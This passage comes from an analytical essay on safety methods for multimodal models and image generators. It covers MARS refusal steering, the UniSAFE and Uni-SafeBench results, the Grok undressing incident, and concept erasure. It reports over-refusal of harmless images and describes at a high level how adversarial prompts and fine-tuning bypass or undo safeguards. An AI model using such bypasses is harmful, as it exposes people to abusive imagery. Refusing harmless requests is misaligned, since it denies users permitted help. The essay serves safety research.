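| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 35.6% → 24.5% |

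These are large gains, though refusing one harmless picture in ten, as InternVL3.5 did, would annoy users. More worryingly, Qwen3.5 lost 11 points on MMMU-Pro and almost 13 on the easier MMMU, which the paper calls "modest over-refusal". Yet it refused hardly any harmless photographs, so a captioning test is evidently a poor guide to how much the method hurts performance on other tasks.

On the neutrally worded requests, MARS raised refusal rates to between 59.2% and 99.5%. A response counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This measure can mislead. InternVL3.5 refused 88.3% of these requests by that count, but a separate safety classifier judged only 79.8% of its responses safe, so at least 8.5% of its responses contained a refusal phrase and still failed the classifier.

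MARS was less dependable on video. Refusals of harmful videos rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5. A rival method, which trains a classifier on harmful pictures, raised InternVL3.5's refusals to 76.9% and beat MARS on three of the four models that take video. But the same classifier made Gemma 3 refuse 71.1% of harmless pictures.

On balance, MARS supports the case for studying language models first. The direction came from text, and the only pictures the method needed were blocks of colour. Eight of them worked nearly as well as 128. With MARS, even LLaVA 1.5, which had refused only 33 of the harmful written instructions, refused about 28 percentage points more of the harmful pictures.

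But a researcher who worked only on text would probably have left out the subtraction, and without it the method made Molmo2 refuse 99.2% of harmless pictures and InternVL3.5 refuse 63.9%. Making the text direction useful required studying how images shift hidden states. This was a modest amount of vision work, much like the changes of layer and reference text that made other text tools work on image tokens. Text directions also may not be enough against deliberate attacks, since the defence built on separate text and image directions did far worse against one attack without the image directions.

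### Comparing a model before and after it learns to see

Batra and colleagues call their search for features altered by multimodal training "model diffing". They took sparse autoencoders that others had trained on a language model and trained them further on the hidden states of the vision-language model built from it. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they could measure the cosine similarity between its directions before and after this further training. They selected features that were active on image questions and whose similarity was in the lowest quarter, then picked those that were active more often on unsafe requests. To remove a feature with direction v, they replaced each hidden state y at the text tokens with y − (y · v)v in every layer.

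The researchers tested the removal on PaliGemma 2, using requests whose harmful purpose is clear only from the picture. Removing the best feature for each of six categories of harm cut the attack success rate by 18 to 28 percentage points. Across all 1,061 candidate features, the average drop was just under 10 points. Some removals made the model produce garbled text instead of refusing, and they had to filter those out.

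A comparison on features for spatial relations suggests that the before-and-after step was worthwhile. When the researchers skipped it and chose features only by how often they were active, removing those features hurt spatial reasoning but also lowered scores on ordinary questions about pictures by about 25 points. When they included the step, those scores fell by 0.1 points.

The safety result is harder to interpret. The judge scored whether a response engaged with the harmful act, so a model that no longer recognised a weapon in the picture would also look safer. Batra and colleagues checked whether the spatial features had a larger effect after instruction tuning than before, but they did not check this for the unsafe features. Nobody has shown that multimodal training created the unsafe features rather than giving existing ones a new input.

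### Refusing because the picture doesn't show the answer

A model may also need to refuse a harmless request when the picture lacks the evidence to answer it. An agent that can't read a date on a blurred invoice should stop and say so. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three models 900 questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying pictures. Without further instructions, the models refused to answer only 13.9%, 26.6% and 34.7% of them.

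Instructing the models to refuse when evidence was lacking raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. An instruction to refuse questions that shouldn't be answered, with no reason given, raised them by 18 to 41 points, while an instruction to refuse harmful requests changed them by −2 to 13 points. Moving the instruction about evidence from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points in the two InternVL3 models and raised them by 15 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The instruction's position shouldn't matter this much if refusals only reflected whether a model had detected missing evidence.

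Further training had the strongest effect. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals raised refusal rates to between 88% and 95%, though in one model almost a third of the responses both refused and tried to answer. None of the trained models refused a plain request to describe a picture.

Suresh and colleagues then built a steering vector from questions that each model had naturally refused or answered. It raised refusals by 1 to 15 points, whichever instruction the model was given, while random vectors didn't reliably raise them. The effect is small but fairly specific. Someone could compare this vector with the refusal direction for harmful requests. If the two are nearly the same, MARS may partly be making models more reluctant in general, which a count of refusals wouldn't reveal.

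### Pictures that models make

Unified models raise the same problem for output. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 6,802 test cases across seven tasks, four that produce images and three that produce text. The table gives the share of cases in which each of four of the systems tested produced something harmful.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | BAGEL | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
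| Draw from a written prompt | 26.4% | 44.0% | 66.8% | 55.8% |
| Edit a picture | 29.0% | 51.6% | 55.0% | 44.9% |
| Combine two pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% | not supported | 26.1% |
| Edit a picture over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% | 60.2% | 17.4% |
| Answer a written prompt | 6.2% | 36.4% | 54.5% | 44.3% |
| Answer a prompt shown as a picture of text | 5.5% | 26.5% | 46.1% | 32.8% |
| Answer a question about a picture | 12.7% | 36.0% | 42.0% | 34.6% |

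GPT-5 averaged 8.1% for text and 30.4% for images. In 11 of the 12 systems that could do both, drawing from a written prompt was also riskier than answering one. This looks like strong evidence that safety training on text doesn't cover images.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. The four picture tasks use one set of harmful outcomes and the three text tasks use another, so GPT-5 didn't get the same requests in both. Only the text tasks include cybersecurity, privacy and fraud. The gap may also be between separate networks rather than within one. The Gemini results come from one model for text and another for pictures, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many weights its systems share between writing and drawing.

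The two companies' systems also refuse requests for pictures differently from requests for text. GPT-5 mostly declined harmful text requests in its own words, but when either company's system refused to make a picture, the surrounding software blocked the request and returned an error or nothing. What the model learned probably contributes a lot to the lower risk of GPT-5's text, whereas the picture refusals may come entirely from filters.

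A low harm score can also mean that a model is incompetent. OmniGen2 looks safest at editing over several turns, which is one of the hardest tasks. In UniSAFE, Lee and colleagues suspect that open models often fail to follow such instructions and produce something harmless by accident. Show-o never gave a harmful answer when the prompt came as a picture of text, most likely because it couldn't read the text. Its successor, Show-o2, has a better language model and gave harmful answers to 54.1% of ordinary written prompts, compared with 15.5% for Show-o.

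### Why the benchmarks disagree about BAGEL

Results on Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, seem to show the opposite. It contains 2,939 harmful requests, also across seven tasks. A response counts as safe only if the judge finds it harmless both on its own and given what the user wanted. BAGEL's responses were safe 63.6% of the time when it was asked to generate an image from a prompt, but only 38.6% when it was asked a harmful question about a harmless picture.

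Whether BAGEL is safer at drawing than at answering depends on the kind of question and the kind of drawing. It also passed 80.3% of the time when the picture and the question each looked harmless and only the combination was dangerous, and 45.0% of the time when editing pictures.

BAGEL also never refused to make a picture, and neither did any other open model in Uni-SafeBench. Its 63.6% therefore comes entirely from pictures that the judge found harmless. Peng and colleagues note that BAGEL may score well on privacy only because it can't draw a recognisable person. They also argue that the structure of open models makes refusal hard, because a separate process makes the picture.

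The two benchmarks give different results even for the same model on the same task. When generating images from a prompt, BAGEL failed 66.8% of the time in UniSAFE and 36.4% in Uni-SafeBench. The choice of judge may explain part of the gap. UniSAFE averages three AI judges, and their estimates of BAGEL's failure rate on this task ranged from 55.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 79.8% (GPT-5 nano). Even the lowest estimate is far above the Uni-SafeBench figure, so the prompts probably differ in difficulty as well.

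Uni-SafeBench uses a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to judge whether responses are harmful. When a much larger version repeated the judging, the share of responses rated harmful in light of the request rose from 23.3% to 31.2%. Edited pictures were the hardest to judge. When the small judge didn't see the request, it agreed with people on only 80% of them, since a slight change to a face may look innocent to anyone who doesn't know why it was requested.

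In UniSAFE, the average rating from the three AI judges had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings across models and tasks, so the rankings of models are more reliable than any single percentage. But people, unlike the AI judges, rated GPT-5's answers to questions about pictures as slightly riskier than the pictures it drew from written prompts. The gap between text and pictures in GPT-5 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

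Both benchmarks tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5, which newer systems have replaced. No one seems to have published comparable results on the leading models of late 2026.

### What internal analysis adds

Anyone with access to a model can find by testing it that refusals weaken when the harmful content is in an image, that unified models lose refusals they once had, and that open models don't refuse to draw harmful images. Developers can respond by adding images to their safety training and tests. Neither step requires interpretability, and the most useful safety finding for a company shipping a product next month is probably a table of failure rates.

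Internal analysis has explained why a text direction misfires on pictures and provided a repair that needs no harmful pictures. It could also show whether a model drew something harmful because it didn't recognise the request as harmful, or because it did but nothing connected that recognition to the drawing. These failures look the same from outside but need different repairs. When Lee and colleagues asked models to judge their own outputs, most models agreed with the outside judges only about 60% of the time, but a model's judgement of a finished picture doesn't show what it represented while drawing.

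Researchers could test this directly by taking the refusal direction from the text side of BAGEL or UniAR and measuring how active it is while the model processes a harmful drawing request. If the direction is strongly active and the model draws anyway, text training has taught it to recognise harm, and developers only need to make the drawing process respond. If the direction is inactive, the training hasn't carried over to drawing requests. Steering towards refusal might not help in either case, because a model producing image tokens has no obvious way to refuse and might just draw a worse picture.

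## Whether internal methods prevent misuse of image generators better than other safeguards

An image generator has no obvious way to refuse a request, so its developers or operators have to prevent harmful pictures by other means. On 29 December 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X, gained a feature for editing photographs on request. People used it to undress strangers in photographs, and the results appeared publicly on X. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, Grok produced them in nine days.

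The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some of men and children. The group used AI to help sort a sample of 20,000 of Grok's 4.6 million images, judged 65% of the sample sexualised, and applied that share to the total. SpaceDaily reported that about 23,000 of the 3 million appeared to show children. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, only paying users could use the image feature from 9 January, and limits on undressing people followed on 14 January.

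Child abuse imagery is also increasing. The Internet Watch Foundation, in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), counted 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The charity's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports 3,440 AI videos, a rise of 26,362%, which implies only 13 the year before. Because videos increased by more than the combined total did, the number of still images must have fallen. In *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, Jacques (2026) adds that 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos. Children are also reporting more fakes of themselves. A British helpline received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026 and 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s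 reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, though these include pictures faked without AI.

Some of the new laws deal with images already posted. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones. ComplexDiscovery's *Three Jurisdictions, Two Weeks* contrasts this approach, which British regulators share, with the EU's focus on the systems that make the images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July, and since 2 December the Act has banned systems that generate child abuse imagery or sexual depictions of identifiable people without their consent. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, providers may still sell a generator if it has adequate technical safeguards against such material. Companies with generators on the market before August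 also had until 2 December to start adding machine-readable marks to their output.

Neither rule requires a developer to understand the network. Euronews (2026) reads the ban as requiring permanent blocks in a developer's core software. But the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) describes it as requiring reasonable and adequate measures that reliably prevent the material, account for foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that people observe or report. A good filter could meet that description, so interpretability has to compete with simpler safeguards.

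### Rewriting the weights

One form of concept erasure trains a generator to do the opposite of what a prompt asks. Let p₀ be the original model's noise prediction without a prompt, and p₁ its prediction for an unwanted prompt such as "gun". Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, train a copy of the model to respond to that prompt with

p₀ − λ(p₁ − p₀)

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength. This is the guidance formula that generators use to exaggerate a prompt, with the sign reversed. If p₀ is 0.2 and p₁ is 0.5 at some position, then with λ = 1 the target is −0.1, so the word "gun" now pushes the picture away from guns. An older method called ESD works on the same principle.

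Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training. In cross-attention, a matrix W₀ turns the prompt's vectors into keys or values. UCE replaces it with the matrix W that minimises

sum over unwanted prompts of ‖Wc − W₀c′‖² + sum over other prompts of ‖Wc − W₀c‖²

where c is a prompt's vector and c′ is the vector of a harmless substitute. The first sum makes the network treat the unwanted prompt as the substitute, and the second keeps everything else as it was. A computer can solve this exactly in one calculation.

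These methods need very little interpretability. Their designers had to know that the prompt influences the image through cross-attention, but not how the network represents a particular concept, such as a gun.

### Removing components of attention

Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, looked more closely at how cross-attention turns words into visual features. A cross-attention layer contains several heads, which are separate lookups that run in parallel. For each head, the researchers multiplied the matrix that produces the values by the one that writes them into the image. The resulting matrix M describes everything the head can translate from text to picture. They then split it into simple components:

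M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component detects one direction u in the text and writes one direction v into the image, with strength σ. To find the components for nudity, they compared the average vector c₁ of a prompt that mentions it with the vector c₀ of the same prompt without it:

score = |σ(c₁ · u − c₀ · u)|

If σ is 3 and the two products are 0.5 and 0.1, the score is 1.2. The researchers set the highest-scoring 20% of components to zero across all heads.

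Unlike a developer who uses ESD, the researchers could check what they were about to remove. They looked up the vocabulary items closest to the chosen components in the two most responsive heads and found words such as "nude" and "topless".

They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts designed to produce nudity, many of them adversarial (optimised to get past safeguards). The table shows how often a nudity detector flagged the images generated from four of the test sets.

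| Safeguard | I2P | MMA | P4D | Ring-A-Bell (K16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 68.1% | 69.8% | 97.9% |
| ESD | 13.0% | 24.8% | 50.2% | 76.8% |
| UCE | 8.1% | 41.0% | 38.1% | 22.1% |
| RECE, a later closed-form method | 4.2% | 25.0% | 21.5% | 10.5% |
| Removing components | 4.2% | 17.6% | 18.5% | 41.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong setting | 2.3% | 7.7% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

Removing components outperformed ESD on every test set, but Safe Latent Diffusion outperformed both. Safe Latent Diffusion steers each noise prediction away from unsafe content, which doesn't require examining the network's internals, but its images follow the prompt somewhat less closely. Bae and colleagues plotted each method's nudity rate against how well its ordinary images matched their captions, and removing components offered a competitive trade-off. However, the methods' caption scores were all around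 31 and differed by only about one point. Bae and colleagues also warn that removing more than 30% of the components can degrade images in general.

### Blocking sparse features

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, leave the weights alone and intervene while the picture forms. They trained two sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion, one for styles and one for objects. At each denoising step, they measure a feature's share of all feature activity on pictures with the unwanted concept, and subtract its share on other pictures. Most features score close to zero. For the few that score highly, they replace the feature's strength f with

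γ · m · f

where γ is a negative number and m is the feature's average strength on pictures of the concept. With γ = −1, m = 2 and f = 3, the feature goes from 3 to −6, so the method pushes against the concept as well as removing it. Activity below the feature's usual level stays as it was.

The evaluation used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. A classifier checks whether the unwanted concept is gone from the model's images and whether the model can still draw the other styles and objects.

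| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

SAeUron's result on styles is the best evidence for internal methods. ESD and UCE removed styles slightly more often than SAeUron, but UCE ruined much of the model's other output. When Cywiński and Deja removed six styles one after another, SAeUron degraded the model much less than other methods did. SAeUron also resisted adversarial prompts much better. On objects, SalUn did better overall. It retrains only the weights that matter most for the unwanted concept, which requires some knowledge of the network but no readable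 features.

Blocking features slows generation by about 10%. A bigger drawback is that the autoencoders were trained on the same styles and objects that the benchmark covers, and the method worked less well on concepts outside their training data. The main tests didn't include sexual content. According to *SAEmnesia* (2025), training without labels can also spread one concept over several features. This seems a minor problem for simple objects, since Cywiński and Deja needed only about two features to identify each one. It could be worse for nudity. When Bae and colleagues generated pictures using only the nudity components, they got whole human figures in context, whereas the components for a painter's style produced mostly patterns.

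El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, avoid this by deciding in advance which concept each part of the dictionary stands for. They gave every concept a block of ten numbers, learned the values from about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and can delete a concept by setting its block to zero. They inspected more than 50 pictures in which they had swapped hair colours, a much easier target than nudity. Every swap had worked, though edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture.

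### Steering only what looks unsafe

A steering vector that removes violence from a violent picture may also spoil a picture of a picnic. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with Conditioned Activation Transport, or CAT. They add a correction to the hidden state h of every token in a layer:

h ← h + α · g · (T(a) − a)

Here a is the average hidden state over all the layer's tokens, α is the strength, g is a gate that is 1 if a looks unsafe and 0 otherwise, and T is a small network that turns unsafe averages into safe ones. They trained T on pairs of prompts that differ in little except safety, such as a spiderweb tattoo with and without a swastika. The loss is

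‖a_safe − T(a_unsafe)‖ + λ‖a_safe − T(a_safe)‖

so T has to move unsafe states towards their safe partners and leave safe ones alone. The researchers steered both the text encoder and the network that draws, in the second half of their layers. They tested CAT on Z-Image, a diffusion model, and Infinity, an autoregressive generator. A classifier judged whether the pictures from unsafe prompts were unsafe, and a CLIP score measured how well pictures from ordinary prompts matched those prompts.

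| | Z-Image, unsafe | Z-Image, CLIP | Infinity, unsafe | Infinity, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.9% | 0.35 | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Plain steering vector | 9.6% | 0.34 | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| Linear transport | 2.6% | 0.22 | 2.6% | 0.16 |
| CAT | 7.0% | 0.33 | 4.8% | 0.32 |
| CAT, text encoder only | 2.2% | 0.32 | 30.4% | 0.32 |

Under linear transport, which rescales and shifts each coordinate, Infinity's images hardly match their prompts, with a CLIP score of only 0.16. This undercuts the method's apparent safety advantage over the other full methods.

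CAT is clearly better than the plain vector on Infinity, but the gap on Z-Image is small. The researchers held out a tenth of their 2,300 pairs for testing, so the Z-Image rates of 9.6% and 7.0% correspond to 22 and 16 pictures. The best setting on Z-Image also kept the gate always open, which leaves only the training loss to protect ordinary pictures. Steering both parts was clearly necessary only on Infinity, although Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that it gives the best results. On Z-Image, steering the text encoder alone was safer and gave almost the same CLIP score.

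They also trained CAT on sexual content alone, the category closest to the problem Grok caused. On Z-Image, the plain vector left 7.3% of pictures unsafe and CAT about 5%. Those percentages fit a test of just 41 prompts, so the difference is probably one picture. On Infinity, CAT left about half as many unsafe pictures as the plain vector, but it lowered the CLIP score from 0.32 to 0.22, while the vector didn't lower it. For this kind of content, the plain vector again did about as well as CAT.

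### What a filter would have scored

None of these studies compared its method with a filter on finished pictures. Bae and colleagues counted a picture as a failure if the detector NudeNet flagged it, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues did the same with the classifier ShieldGemma. A company that hosts a generator could therefore get a failure rate of zero by either study's measure if it ran that study's program on every picture and withheld whatever the program flagged.

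Such a filter would let through everything the classifier misses and block some harmless pictures. But the studies also counted the pictures the classifier missed as successes for the internal methods. To find out whether an internal method prevents anything a filter would miss, people would have to look at the pictures that both the method and the filter let through.

Filters on real services miss many harmful pictures, as GPT-5's results on the UniSAFE benchmark showed, so a second layer would help. If CAT failed to stop 7% of unsafe requests and a filter independently caught 90% of those, 0.7% would get through. But the two layers might fail on the same unusual pictures, which would make the combined rate higher.

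An internal method can also return a usable picture where a filter would return an error. This helps someone who asks for a woman walking into the sea and never wanted nudity. It matters less for preventing abuse, because the abuser doesn't get the picture they want either way.

For the abuse on X, filters have an advantage that better interpretability wouldn't remove. Those edits were wrong because they showed real people who hadn't agreed to them. A bikini is harmless in an advertisement, and nothing in the picture shows whether its subject consented. But a service can see that someone has uploaded a photograph of a person and asked to undress them, and it can refuse every such request. The methods above were tested on images generated from written prompts, and none of the main results involved editing an uploaded photograph or making a video.

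Fraud is even harder to prevent with concept erasure, because a fake receipt or a portrait of a company's director contains nothing a developer would want to erase from a model.

Marking the output is more useful there, because a bank or a newspaper can check for the mark. But watermarks and provenance records (signed data about where a file came from) don't stop anyone from making a picture, and a girl whose classmates share a fake nude of her is hurt even if everybody knows it's fake. Marking also depends on the generator's owner, since someone who runs an open model can leave it out.

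### When users have the weights

Filters work only where somebody enforces them. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, and people who make child abuse imagery have a strong motive to do so. Changing the model itself could matter most when its weights are public.

When a generator's weights are published, users can leave out SAeUron and CAT as easily as a filter, because both are additions that run alongside the generator. A safeguard is part of the published model only if it changes the weights. ESD and UCE do this, and a developer could also save Bae and colleagues' edited attention matrices in the published weights.

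Users often train open models further, for example to draw their own dog. Li and colleagues tested whether concept erasure survives this further training. They removed the concept "gun" from Stable Diffusion with several methods, fine-tuned each resulting model on four pictures of a dog, and then prompted it for images of guns.

| Method | Ordinary prompts, before → after | Adversarial prompts, before → after |
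|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 20% → 51% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 36% → 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 10% → 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 36% → 56% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |

ESD's model drew guns again for about a quarter of ordinary requests, even though nobody was trying to bring them back. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) summarises other tests with similar results, in which many erasure methods left traces of the erased concept in the model.

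Li and colleagues' own method, SHACE, relies on an internal analysis. They fine-tuned the original model on unrelated subjects and looked for attention heads whose outputs kept the same directions and strength. Later training tends to return these stable heads to their original behaviour, which may undo an erasure that depends on them. SHACE freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure to force the change into other parts of the network.

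Comparing SHACE with other choices of heads makes this explanation less convincing. With no heads frozen, guns came back in 34% of pictures from ordinary prompts. The rate was 6% with SHACE, and 4% when either 30 random heads or the 30 *least* stable heads were frozen instead. So freezing some heads helped a lot, but the choice of heads hardly mattered on these prompts. Against adversarial prompts, SHACE did much better, with guns in 16% of pictures compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable ones, but most of that lead existed before the fine-tuning.

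Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor any similar method offers a general guarantee against someone deliberately retraining a model on the erased concept, which is the case that matters for abuse imagery. Erasure can stop an open model from producing forbidden content by accident and make deliberate misuse harder, but it can't reliably stop someone determined.

Leaving the content out of the training data is a better starting point, because less of it can then be recovered from the model. Cywiński and Deja call retraining a large generator on cleaned data costly and impractical. That is true for a finished model, but developers can clean the data before they train the next one. Removing abuse imagery may not be enough if the data still contains both children and adult nudity, because a model can combine concepts. Developers would have to leave out one of the two as well. Even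 then, users could train the model on the missing material themselves.

This creates a problem for open models under the EU's ban. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (April 2026), published before the ban was adopted, argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when someone else bypasses them. But fine-tuning is a foreseeable use of an open model, and a safeguard that fails after fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog is hard to call reliable. Before publishing the weights, a provider should at least test whether erasure survives ordinary fine-tuning.

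### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Filters block nudity well because their developers know what to look for. An auditor checking for bias, however, may not know what a generator leaves out, and a list of categories such as gender and race would miss biases in any other category.

Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, use a sparse autoencoder to look for things that a generator represents but rarely draws. They generate many pictures from one prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", and give each feature the score

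s = d · (1 − ν)

where ν is how often the feature is active and d is how far the pictures that activate it lie from the average picture, according to CLIP. Both run from 0 to 1. A feature with ν = 0.1 and d = 0.8 scores 0.72. The score includes d because a feature that is rarely active may just be noise.

For pictures of doctors, the method identified women as too rare, but also doctors in framed portraits. On prompts about professions, the properties it identified appeared in about 20% of Stable Diffusion's pictures. Sreelatha and colleagues compare this with 94% for OpenBias, an earlier tool, but OpenBias looks for properties that are too common, so the gap only confirms that each tool finds the kind of property it was designed to find. Their study with 25 people is better evidence. Out of ten random pictures of chief executives, participants found the properties in an average of 0.7, and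 out of ten of sheriffs, in 2.6. When the researchers had a language model add the missing properties to prompts, the pictures became much more evenly distributed and matched the original prompts only slightly less well.

The method can't find what the model never learned, so it misses any group absent from the training data. It also found more hard-to-interpret features in FLUX than in older generators. The main experiments didn't include the obvious alternative, which is to have a vision-language model describe a few thousand pictures and list whatever rarely appears. Since the method looks only for properties that show up in some pictures, this approach might find many of the same things.

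### Interpretability or safety engineering

The damage from Grok's editing feature would justify much more work on safeguards, but it is a weak argument for interpretability in particular. A company that hosts a generator should first check uploaded photographs, requests and finished pictures, and fix the gaps that people report. Developers of open models should focus first on what goes into the training data. Internal methods are a lower priority, but they can add a layer of protection to hosted services and make open models somewhat harder to misuse.

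SAeUron's results on styles show that developers can sometimes use readable features to remove one concept from a generator with less damage than retraining causes. This matters most when they want to keep the generator broadly useful, for instance after an artist objects to imitations. But as Xu and colleagues caution, interpreting a feature doesn't establish that it controls what the model draws, so each new use needs its own test.

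No company appears to have announced that it chose an internal method over a filter. A trial on a hosted service could show whether one should. The company would run its usual filters on all requests, add an internal method for half of them, and have people judge a sample of the pictures that get through. If the internal method prevented many harmful pictures that the filters missed, without spoiling ordinary ones, preventing misuse would be a good reason to study how image generators work inside.
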